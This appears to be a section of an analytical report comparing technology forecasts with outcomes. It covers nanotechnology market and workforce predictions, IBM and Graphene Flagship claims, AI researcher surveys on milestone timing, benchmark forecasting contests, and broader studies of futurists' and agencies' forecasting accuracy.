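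Lux later forecast about $3 trillion for 2015 as well, according to the American Ceramic Society. Nanowerk's *Nanotechnology market forecasts* (2010) called BCC's much lower figure more honest. That figure consisted of about $19 billion for nanomaterials, $6.8 billion for the tools used to make and study them, and $0.2 billion for devices.

### A $20 coating on a $30,000 car

Suppose a carmaker puts a $20 scratch-resistant coating containing nanoparticles on a $30,000 car. An analyst who counts only nanomaterials adds at most $20 to the estimated size of the market, while one who counts products containing them adds $30,000.

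If the carmaker was already using an ordinary coating at the same price, the second analyst's market grows by $30,000 even though nobody has spent any more money. By that method, putting the new coating on 33 million cars, a little over a third of the vehicles made worldwide each year, would create a trillion-dollar nanotechnology market, while carmakers would spend only $667 million on the coating.

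Analysts counted the full price of products that contained only small amounts of nanomaterial. Nanowerk's *Debunking the trillion dollar nanotechnology market size hype* explains that Lux included the full price of every Chevrolet Impala because one component contained nanoparticles. Cientifica gave the example of a $100 dose of a drug containing 10 cents' worth of nanomaterial, and counted the full $100. Lux expected nanomaterials themselves to earn $3.6 billion in 2010, about 0.2% of the roughly $1.5 trillion it expected for all products containing nanotechnology.

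Neither method measures how much difference nanotechnology makes. If buyers would pay $50 extra for a car that resists scratches, the coating is worth about $50, which is more than the coating's price but far less than the car's. The drug might be useless without its 10 cents of nanomaterial, and if so, most of the $100 depends on nanotechnology. A better estimate would compare each product with the best version that manufacturers could make without nanotechnology, but that takes much more work than adding up sales.

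### Did the original forecast come true?

Bergeson & Campbell's *NSF Announces Availability of Market Report on Emerging Nanotechnology* (2014) summarises a new count by Lux, which the NSF announced in February 2014. Lux found that worldwide revenue from products containing nanotechnology rose from $339 billion in 2010 to $731 billion in 2012 and more than $1 trillion in 2013. By this count, the NSF's forecast came true two years early.

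| What counts | Evidence | $1 trillion by 2015? |
|---|---|---|
| Full price of any product containing emerging nanotechnology | Over $1 trillion in 2013 | Yes, with a slippage of −2 years |
| Products in which nanotechnology plays a key role | No agreed list of such products | Cannot be decided |
| Nanomaterials, tools and devices only | $26 billion forecast for 2015 | No, too high by a factor of nearly 40 if BCC was about right |

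The second row matters because officials later restated the forecast as covering products in which nanotechnology would play a key role. A car with a $20 coating would count in the first row but surely not in the second. Roco's original word, "affected", fits the first row best, so the forecast should count as correct as he worded it. But that wording was so broad that a correct forecast is little evidence that nanotechnology had transformed anything.

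Lux's own forecast did much worse on the same measure. Sales grew by about 37% in 2013, and another year at that rate would have brought them to about $1.4 trillion in 2014, a little over half of the $2.6 trillion Lux had forecast. In 2010, sales were less than a quarter of its forecast for that year.

All these counts are rough. In April 2008, Lux's president told a Senate committee that sales of products with emerging nanotechnology were about $88 billion in 2007 (Nordan, 2008, *Change Required for the National Nanotechnology Initiative as Commercialization Eclipses Discovery*). The later Lux figures reported by the American Ceramic Society put sales for the same year at nearly $150 billion. The NSF also helped pay for the 2014 count that confirmed its own forecast.

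*Small science, big impact on the U.S. economy* (Kiley, 2023), a later study for the US programme, gives far lower figures. It reports that nanotechnology companies in the United States earned $67–83 billion in 2022, or $268–297 billion with chipmakers included. Even the larger total is below the $318 billion that Lux had counted for the United States nine years earlier. The fall comes from the change in method, not from a shrinking industry, because the new study left out large companies for which nanotechnology was only part of the business, such as drug makers and oil refiners.

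The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025), which announced the latest official review, compares about $40 billion of federal investment between 2002 and 2022 with nearly $1 trillion of revenue at private nanotechnology companies. That revenue covers about twenty years and averages some $50 billion a year, so it can't confirm a forecast of $1 trillion in a single year. It also isn't a return on the $40 billion, because the companies had to pay their own staff and suppliers, and some of them would have existed without the federal programme.

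### Two million workers

Roco also forecast that the industry would need 2 million nanotechnology workers, a figure calculated by dividing the forecast $1 trillion by $500,000 of output per worker. The workers were then allocated to regions according to sales of one manufacturer's microscopes, which gave the United States 800,000 to 900,000.

By one estimate, 400,000 people worldwide worked in nanotechnology in 2008, including 150,000 in the United States. Growth of 25% a year would have brought the world total to about 1.9 million by 2015. The next good count covers only the United States. Kiley (2022), in *Impact of the NNI on the U.S. economy*, reports that in the 2017 Economic Census about 3,700 firms with 171,000 employees described themselves as mainly doing nanotechnology research and development. That workforce was a fifth of the size forecast for the United States by 2015.

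The census figure is too low, because each firm could choose only one industry code and a chipmaker would normally choose semiconductors. American chip companies employ perhaps a quarter of a million people, and including all of them would bring the total to about half the forecast.

The forecast would also have meant little if products like the coated car had made it come true. Two million people might well have been making $1 trillion of such products in 2015, but most would have been doing the same jobs as before.

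### IBM's laboratory on a chip

IBM's "5 in 5" lists named five technologies that the company expected to change people's lives within five years. For the January 2017 edition, *The Power of Thinking Big* (Krishna, 2017) predicted that medical "labs on a chip" would detect traces of disease in bodily fluids and diagnose it "before we experience any symptoms".

The chip sorts exosomes, tiny bubbles that carry material from cells into blood, urine and saliva. It contains rows of silicon pillars with gaps of different sizes. As fluid flows between the pillars, exosomes of different sizes take different paths, so researchers can collect each group separately. Darrow (2017) reported in Fortune that such sensors, together with AI to interpret the results, could make the equipment cheaper and widely used within five years.

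IBM's researchers had already used chips to sort particles about 20 nanometres across. But by January 2022 doctors were not routinely using such chips to find disease in people without symptoms, and they still aren't.

After collecting exosomes, researchers still have to establish which ones indicate a disease, and a test for healthy people has to be extremely accurate. Suppose 100 people in a group of 100,000 have an early cancer. A test that detects 90% of cancers and wrongly flags 1% of healthy people would find 90 of the cancers and give 999 other people a false alarm, so about eleven in twelve positive results would be wrong. Showing that such a test does more good than harm usually takes a trial that follows thousands of people for years, which leaves little time to sell the product within five years.

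One of the other four predictions was also clearly wrong. IBM expected "hyperimaging", which would let people see through objects and fog, to be widely available in daily life. The remaining three were about analysing speech for signs of illness, combining data about the physical world, and detecting pollution with light-based sensors. These can't be scored because IBM gave no level of use or accuracy for any of them.

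Krishna wrote that many earlier predictions in the series had been "highly accurate", but the examples don't show that. In 2013 IBM predicted that doctors would routinely use patients' DNA to keep them well. The evidence offered was a set of research partnerships on cancer treatment, which might lead to a product but didn't show that doctors had adopted one. The evidence for the 2012 prediction of digital taste buds was a program that suggested recipes.

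### The Graphene Flagship

The European Union allowed more than five years for graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick that is very strong and an excellent conductor. In 2013 the EU and its member states began the Graphene Flagship, a ten-year, €1 billion research project. Chemistry World's *A decade on how has the EU's €1 billion gamble to get* describes the project's aim as bringing graphene to market in faster electronics, longer-lasting batteries and greener building materials. In 2018, the middle of the period covered here, the end of the project was five years away.

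When the Graphene Flagship ended in 2023, its director, Jari Kinaret, counted 17 spin-off companies and a little over 100 products on the market, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023). The spin-offs had raised about €130 million in private funding. The Flagship's *Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration* lists 20 companies, 108 products and 387 patent applications. Publications were about seven times the target.

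A hundred products is an achievement for a material that physicists first isolated in 2004. But that count doesn't show how widely the products are used, and the project had set no target for how many batteries or buildings should contain graphene. Andrea Ferrari, its science and technology officer, said it had fulfilled its ten-year vision, but CORDIS's *Graphene Flagship Core Project 3*, the official report on the last phase, describes the project as "well on the way" to taking graphene from laboratories to society.

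Estimates of the economic effect differ even more. Ferrari told Chemistry World that the Flagship had generated €5.9 billion and helped to create 81,622 jobs. Chalmers University of Technology, which coordinated the project, cites a study by the research institute WifOR that gives €3.8 billion and 38,400 jobs. WifOR's figures cover 2014 to 2030, so they are partly a forecast. Over those 17 years, €3.8 billion is about €220 million a year, or roughly 0.001% of the EU's economy. That would be a respectable result for a research programme, but it is far too small to count as transforming industry.

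Manufacturers had difficulty adopting graphene partly because, as Harper points out in *Whatever Happened to Nanotechnology?*, suppliers sold many different materials under that name, and the best one for a conductive ink may be wrong for a plastic or a membrane. Each customer had to find a suitable version, check that every batch was the same, and test it in its own product.

### What reached industry

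Some nanotechnology is now extremely common.

- **Chips.** Every competitive semiconductor product had nanoscale features by 2022, according to Kiley. Smaller transistors let manufacturers fit more of them on a chip, and each uses less energy.
- **Coatings.** By 2008 millions of cars had coatings improved by nanotechnology, Nordan told the Senate.
- **Batteries.** The American company A123 Systems made electrodes from tiny particles of lithium iron phosphate. Lithium has a shorter distance to travel in a small particle, so the battery can deliver power faster. A123 sold batteries for power tools, hoped to supply electric cars, and went bankrupt in 2012. Lithium iron phosphate has since become one of the main battery materials for electric cars, with Chinese companies making most of it.
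- **Vaccines.** The mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 carry their genetic instructions in fatty particles roughly 100 nanometres across. Without the particles, the body would break down the mRNA before it reached the inside of a cell. People have received billions of doses.

Few people who buy a phone or get a vaccination think of either as nanotechnology. Harper argues that this is a sign of success. The investment bubble burst and the label faded, but existing industries absorbed the useful parts of the technology. Oxford Nanopore, for example, reads DNA by passing it through nanoscale holes, but its customers think of it as a sequencing company.

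Harper founded Cientifica, so this is a fairly candid insider's account. Harper recalls that in 2003 the firm called the idea of a single nanotechnology market close to meaningless. Four years later, Cientifica published its $2.95 trillion forecast for that market.

### Could nanotechnology have failed?

Harper's view is plausible, but in its loosest form no outcome could count against it. Someone who holds it could treat strong sales of a product with nanoscale parts as a success for nanotechnology, attribute the collapse of a nanotechnology company to the bubble, and explain a lack of any mention of nanotechnology by saying that industry has absorbed it.

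Chips are the clearest example of the problem. Manufacturers had been shrinking transistors since the 1960s, and in about 2003 the smallest features passed below 100 nanometres. That made chipmaking, one of the world's largest industries, nanotechnology by definition, although it had not changed direction. Chipmakers would probably have reached that scale even if no government had funded a nanotechnology programme. In Kiley's figures for 2022, they account for about $200 billion of American nanotechnology revenue, nearly three times as much as all other companies together.

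The claim becomes testable with a stricter rule, such as counting only products that would not work without their nanoscale part. That rule would include chips and mRNA vaccines but exclude the coated car, and probably a large share of the trillion dollars that Lux counted in 2013. A second rule could count only products that depended on research begun under the nanotechnology programmes. It would exclude most of the progress in chips, and the vaccines would be arguable, since scientists had been developing fatty particles to carry drugs for decades.

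Roco also made a more specific, testable forecast, which the National Research Council set out in 2006. Products would come in four generations: passive materials such as coatings from 2001, active structures such as transistors and targeted drugs from about 2005, systems with many nanoscale parts from about 2010, and molecular systems from about 2015, in which each molecule would be designed for a particular job, like a machine part. The first two generations arrived roughly on time, partly because nanoscale transistors were already on sale. Whether the third did depends on what counts as a system. The fourth is at least eleven years late. Chemists have built molecular machines in laboratories, and three of them won the 2016 Nobel Prize for this work, but no industry depends on these machines.

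The official reviews also suggest that the benefits came more slowly than supporters expected. In 2008 Nordan told the Senate that nanotechnology had moved from discovery to commercialisation, after the roughly twenty years he thought such technologies usually need. Seventeen years later the National Academies found that the United States was still in the early stages of seeing returns on its investment. The reviewers were arguing for more funding, so they had a reason to stress future gains, but evidence of a completed transformation would have strengthened their case.

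They recommended that Congress renew the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and concentrate on shared laboratories, instruments and technical staff. This fits Harper's account, since researchers in medicine, energy and computing can all use an electron microscope without belonging to a nanotechnology industry. Harper also treats continued federal funding as a sign of health. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) gives the request for that year as $1.45 billion, a third less than the record $2.2 billion requested for 2025. Neither figure is good evidence of whether industry has adopted nanotechnology, because a government can cut research on a technology companies use widely or keep funding one they never adopt.

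## AI researchers' forecasts of what AI could do

Executives and equipment makers mostly expected too much too soon, but AI researchers often underestimated how fast their own field would progress. In a 2016 survey, their predictions of when AI would be able to do particular tasks were a few years too late for writing and coding, and decades too late for mathematics.

### The 2016 survey

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a May and June 2016 survey of everyone who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers invited, 352 (21%) replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, so that people with strong views would not be more likely to reply. Respondents had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for non-respondents, but their forecasts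 of when human-level AI would arrive did not clearly vary with seniority.

The survey included 32 narrow milestones, each shown to a random group of 24 to 52 people. Respondents estimated when each would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to, so these were forecasts of capability alone. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and reported the year in which the average reached 50%. They also asked when machines could do certain whole jobs "better and more cheaply than human workers".

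| Milestone | What counts | Even chance by | Reached | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry Birds | Beats the best players on new levels | 2019 | Not by February 2023 | At least 3 years |
| Poker | Plays well enough to win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | 2019 (Pluribus) | −1 year |
| Laundry | Folds as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee | 2022 | Not by the end of 2025; robots were slower | At least 3 years |
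| StarCraft 2 | Beats the best players at least half the time | 2022 | Not shown; AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of players in 2019 | Unclear |
| Transcription | Transcribes varied accents in a noisy place as well as a typical person | 2024 | 2022 (Whisper) | −2 years |
| Translation | Matches a fluent amateur for most text in most popular languages | 2024 | About 2023 (GPT-4) | About −1 year |
| Coding | Writes clear, efficient Python for simple algorithms such as sorting | 2024 | 2021 (Codex) | −3 years |
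| School essay | Would get a high grade in history and pass plagiarism detectors | 2026 | 2023 (GPT-4) | −3 years |
| Truck driving | Machines could do the job better and more cheaply | 2027 | Not reached | Not yet due |
| Retail sales | Machines could do the job better and more cheaply | 2031 | Not reached | Not yet due |
| Competition mathematics | Matches the best entrants in the Putnam, a contest for university students | 2050 | 2025 (DeepSeekMath-V2) | −25 years |
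| Research mathematics | Routinely and autonomously devises and proves theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2026, on a loose reading | −33 years |

Several of these outcomes are matters of judgement. GPT-4 got the top mark on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, and DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam paper, on which the best student got 90. The coding result is less clear. The survey described a system given only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of sorting, but Codex had trained on huge amounts of public code, which must have included many sorting programs.

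The verdict on research mathematics depends most on the milestone's wording. AI has proved hundreds of theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove, so "routinely" seems fair. But the milestone also requires AI to come up with the theorems, and most of these were existing conjectures. People also guided some of the work. On a strict reading, AI has not clearly reached this milestone, though the forecast will be right only if AI takes until 2059 to do so.

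### Early on mathematics, late on laundry

AI reached the language and coding milestones one to three years early and the mathematics milestones decades early, but it is late on laundry folding. There is less evidence on physical work than on language because the forecasts for truck driving and retail sales are not yet due. Driverless trucks already carry freight on a few routes, but the truck-driving forecast for 2027 requires machines able to do the whole job for less than a driver costs.

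Forecasts about games had mixed results, perhaps because laboratories lost interest. DeepMind moved on to other problems after AlphaStar, and a well-funded laboratory that spent a year on Angry Birds might well have beaten human players. The lack of a demonstration therefore doesn't prove that a task was infeasible.

The respondents also got the order of advances wrong. They expected AI to drive trucks 23 years before it could match the best Putnam entrants. Of the four occupations in the survey, they expected "AI researcher" to be the last to be automated, at least 80 years away. The difficulty of physical work was already known, since the roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers play board games than to make them see and move as well as a small child. Mathematics probably advanced faster partly because a computer can check a proof, which lets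 a model attempt millions of problems and learn from each result. A robot learning to fold shirts has to practice on real ones, one at a time.

A single early success doesn't disprove a forecast that AI had an even chance of winning the Putnam by 2050. But respondents who were asked to give the year for a fixed probability typically said AI would have a 10% chance of winning by 2031, and it did so in 2025, six years earlier. The same method gave a 90% chance that laundry folding would be feasible by 2026.

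Levermore (2023) scored all 32 milestones as of February 2023, using only the answers from that version of the questions. By his count ten had happened, and the respondents had expected about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. It would have been worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.27) or to happen 1.5 times as soon (0.29). Levermore concluded that they had done fairly well, though AI had progressed faster than expected in text and coding and more slowly in games and robotics.

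Giving every milestone a 28% chance, which also implies about nine successes, would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the respondents' score. They were roughly right about how many milestones AI would reach, but their views on which ones hardly improved the score. Those views contained some information, since shuffling the forecasts among the milestones worsened the score to 0.31, but the benefit only about made up for the confident answers that were wrong. Levermore also rounded many probabilities down, which he thought penalised the respondents unfairly.

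Levermore scored the forecasts two weeks before GPT-4 came out, and marked school essays and translation as not yet achieved. The forecasts' largest errors, on mathematics, emerged later.

### How wording moved the answers by decades

The 2016 survey asked about human-level AI in two ways. Most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A smaller group estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation, and their date was 77 years later. Because occupations consist of tasks, the second date should have been no later than the first.

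| Survey | Every task, 10% chance | Every task, 50% chance | Every occupation, 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) suggests several explanations for the gap but does not establish which is right. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons and other specific jobs, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem further off. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would replace everyone, although they were told to consider only feasibility. If so, part of the gap is the time they expected adoption to take.

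Even asking AI researchers for a year instead of a probability changes their forecasts. In 2023, those who gave the year in which machines would have an even chance of beating humans at every task put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied 34 years. The same thing happened with small milestones in 2016. The median respondent said AI would have an even chance of writing a top-40 song in ten years, but the median probability that it could do so within ten years was 27.5%. Nobody knows which way of asking is more accurate, so the researchers who run the surveys average the two results.

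Forecasts also differed by where respondents had been undergraduates. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected human-level AI in 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America. By 2023 the gap between Asia and the other regions had shrunk to 11 years.

### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The date in the main forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022. *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022) described the forecast as about eight years shorter, because the time remaining had fallen from 45 years to 37, but six of those eight years had passed between the surveys. The survey's organisers later corrected the date forecast in 2022 from 2059 to 2060.

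The next survey, in autumn 2023, followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. It covered six publication venues instead of two and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The forecast date by which AI could do every task moved 13 years earlier, and the date by which it could do every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Forecasts for specific tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both surveys, 21 had earlier dates and 11 had later ones, and the average shift was one year.

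The largest remaining errors were again in mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that respondents gave AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top journals within 22 years, and of solving long-standing problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems, within 27. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem within three years of the survey. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of the seven problems, and mathematicians had solved only one when the survey took place. Respondents expected AI to learn to install the electrical wiring in a new house sooner than either, with an even chance within 17 years.

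These researchers knew about ChatGPT, so ignorance of large language models can't explain the error. They had seen models write fluent text but make elementary arithmetic mistakes, and may have taken those mistakes as a sign that models were far from doing real mathematics.

### Forecasts of test scores

Forecasts of scores on a fixed test leave much less room for argument about the outcome. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four such tests through Hypermind, a company that runs forecasting contests. MATH consists of competition problems, mostly from American secondary schools. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics. One of the other two tests involved recognising actions in videos, and the other involved recognising images that someone had altered to fool the model.

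| Test | Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video | June 2022 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered images | June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| MATH | June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| MATH | June 2025 | 52% | About 97%, on a selection of 500 problems |

The best MATH score was 6.9% when the contest began. Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasters expected a score above 50% by 2025, and thought most machine-learning researchers would have expected less. A score of 50.3% was published on 30 June 2022, the last day that counted. If the contest had closed one day earlier, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The later rows are therefore better evidence. By June 2023 the best model had passed the score forecast for June 2025.

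Forecasters did better on their second attempt. In July 2022 Steinhardt forecast the MATH and MMLU results for the following June. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that both results were well within the range he had expected, though he had slightly overestimated MATH and underestimated MMLU. The combined forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, was about as good, but the Hypermind forecasters again missed badly on MMLU.

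A larger contest had similar results. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, recruited 169 people for a tournament on threats to humanity. Some were experts in fields such as AI, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants assigned to the level AI reached. QuALITY, the third test, measures understanding of long passages.

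| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score achieved on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

When these forecasts are scored as four yes-or-no questions, the superforecasters have a Brier score of 0.82 and the experts 0.58. This is a harsh test because all four events happened, and cautious forecasts would have scored better on a set with more events that did not happen. Across all 38 questions that the institute has been able to score, the two groups were about equally accurate.

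The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and experts expected 0.60 million, but the total was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Participants underestimated what software could do in a test, but they were too optimistic about technology that required companies to finance and build plants.

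Some later forecasts about AI have also been too low. In 2025 the institute asked a panel of experts how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, a wording it discusses in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The median answer was 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, but AI met this standard in 2026. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes how much the experts disagreed about 2040, with a quarter giving 81% or more and another quarter 30% or less.

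The panel made a similar error on programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14% of the problems on a hard coding test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of one set of problems soon after the survey closed. The problems change over time, so a later set could be harder.

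AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reviews a set of forecasts for 2025 that were about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on public attention to AI. These forecasts looked only one year ahead, and the people who chose to take part expected unusually rapid progress. Even so, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did no better than those who expected it later.

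### What AI could do by December 2026

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had produced with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

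Alpöge pointed Claude to a promising approach, and Claude's work then went beyond his knowledge of some of the mathematics. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis…* (2026) reports that no human yet fully understands the proof. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the prize, because it wrote the rules before anyone expected AI to compete.

AI had already solved another Millennium Prize problem. In September, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result on the same day as the Riemann proof. It also mentions a rival 900-page proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without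 AI, which mathematicians are still checking.

Mathematicians are still working out how original these proofs are. In October OpenAI had announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step towards proving the full hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said it used many ideas that people had already toyed with but had not managed to put together. Hindustan Times reports that the proof of the full hypothesis looked very different to him at first glance.

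*Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models able to solve the hardest mathematical problems would still struggle with everyday tasks such as planning a wedding.

Vision is one area where AI models remain weak. *HumanSightBench* (2026) describes a test of 2,876 short questions that ordinary people can reliably answer by looking. The questions cover seven kinds of task, from reading text to visual tracking, and the researchers designed them so that a model could not answer from the wording or general knowledge alone. Models showed consistent weaknesses on the test.

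Weak vision may be part of why the automation of physical work is behind schedule, since a robot that folds laundry or serves in a shop has to recognise what is in front of it nearly every time. But a robot built for one job can train on images from that job alone, so it may see well enough where a general model does not. A laundry robot also needs hands that can pick up a crumpled shirt by the right corner, which vision tests do not measure.

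## How accurate technology forecasts have been in general

Four studies of larger collections of forecasts give a rough estimate of how often technology forecasts prove right. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a panel's ratings of 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called very likely in 1967. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) checks forecasts with specific dates for the US Defense Department. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) applies the same method to older reports on technology, population, the economy and natural resources. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, by Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory, covers forecasts from the 1990s about ground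 warfare in 2020.

| Study | Forecasts checked | Horizon | Judges | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | 33 years | 8 technologists and futurists | Average rating of "okay" or better, meaning that it had happened | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Up to 10 years; 11 or more | The research firm's analysts | Happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the date | 38–39%; 14% |
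| Mullins | 435, of which 128 on technology | 10 years or more | The same firm's analysts | The same | 35%; 37% for technology |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | 20–30 years | 10 US Army scientists | Demonstrated, on sale or in experimental use by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |

### Why the success rates differ

The 30% rule requires a five-year forecast to be right to within a year and a half, and a 25-year forecast to within about seven and a half years. Kott and Perconti checked only whether the technology existed by 2020. If armies had a certain kind of drone by 2005, a 1995 forecast that they would have it in 2020 would fail the 30% rule but count as a success under Kott and Perconti's.

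Kott and Perconti also tested whether a capability existed, not whether it had been adopted, because armies often don't buy a new weapon until they need it. Their judges, all civilian employees of the US Army, accepted a qualified prototype in any advanced country as sufficient. But the study was harsh on the forecasters in one respect, because it turned statements like "it is possible, if research succeeds" into plain predictions. It came out two years before the forecasts were due.

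The measured success rate also depends on which documents the forecasts come from. Fye and colleagues found that 14% of technology forecasts with horizons of 11 years or more succeeded, while Mullins found 37% for horizons of ten years or more. Both studies were done at the same firm and used the same rule for counting a success.

The studies agree more about which technologies are predictable. Albright's panel judged about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. In the military study, forecasts about sensing, communications and command scored 87%, compared with 65% for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright suggested that by 1967 computing was already following steady trends in cost and performance, which forecasters could extend. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than the rest,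 but could not explain why from their data.

Kahn and Wiener were right about business computers and satellite broadcasts, and wrong about human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016), written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, concludes that they were far too confident. Their separate list of less likely innovations included "even money bets, give or take a factor of five", which implies a probability above 83% for everything on the main list. A forecaster who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance would have a Brier score of about 0.45.

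### Experts and trends

Fye and colleagues tested nine attributes of forecasts, such as the type of publication and the maturity of the technology. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Expert forecasts were the most likely to name events that eventually happened, while forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate about timing. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes an extension of the study to 1,055 forecasts, in which those based on trends again did better than those based on opinion.

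Mullins also found a wide gap, with success rates of 48% for quantitative trend forecasts and 16% for expert forecasts. However, 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report by the think tank RAND, and half of the 80 trend forecasts came from a United Nations report on urban and rural populations. The gap may therefore reflect those two reports, and the difference between predicting inventions and predicting population growth, as much as it reflects the forecasting methods.

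Mullins also concluded that every method beat random guessing, which would have succeeded 21% of the time. The statistical test does not support this, because it could only show that a method was worse than guessing. The experts scored slightly below 21%, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

Both studies found that events were as likely to come early as late. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the many late arrivals among the eight cases, because a forecast only has a timing error if the event happened. Mullins's figures give dates for 236 events. On average, these came about a year early and missed their forecast date by about six years in either direction. The other 187 forecasts have no such date. Some concerned quantities that can't arrive late, such as a growth rate over a fixed period. If even half of the rest were for technologies or developments that had still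 not arrived, the errors would lean clearly towards expecting things too soon.

### Science-fiction writers and futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to test people who had not become famous for being right, so Arb Research, a forecasting consultancy, scored predictions from the non-fiction of three leading science-fiction writers. Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead.

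| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Share correct, leaving out ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% |
| Robert Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% |

Together the three were right 44% of the time, or 37% if the ambiguous predictions count as wrong. They did better on what technology would be able to do (51%) than on how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave each of them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the three predicted timing.

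Karnofsky considered this record fine for detailed predictions made with little effort. He was arguing that forecasts about advanced AI should be taken seriously, so he had some reason to prefer that reading. Luu, a technology blogger, reached the opposite conclusion by scoring people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3%, the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7% and the business speaker Patrick Dixon 10%. Steve Yegge, a programmer writing about an industry he knew well, scored 50%, but Luu had picked him from memory as someone with a decent record. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mainly by betting against other people's bold claims.

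Kurzweil's accuracy depends heavily on who grades his predictions. He claims 86%, counting as correct 12 predictions that were off by a year or two. A supporter cited a list of predictions as evidence for that claim, and Luu graded the list as 7% accurate. Karnofsky mentions two outside assessments of Kurzweil's 1999 predictions, which found about as many true as false among those for 2009, but nearly three times as many false as true among those for 2019.

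*Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, a reply to Luu, objects that forecasting an event for 2010 that happens in 2011 is a very different error from forecasting one that never happens. It also notes that graders disagreed widely about a prediction on cochlear implants, probably because they interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently.

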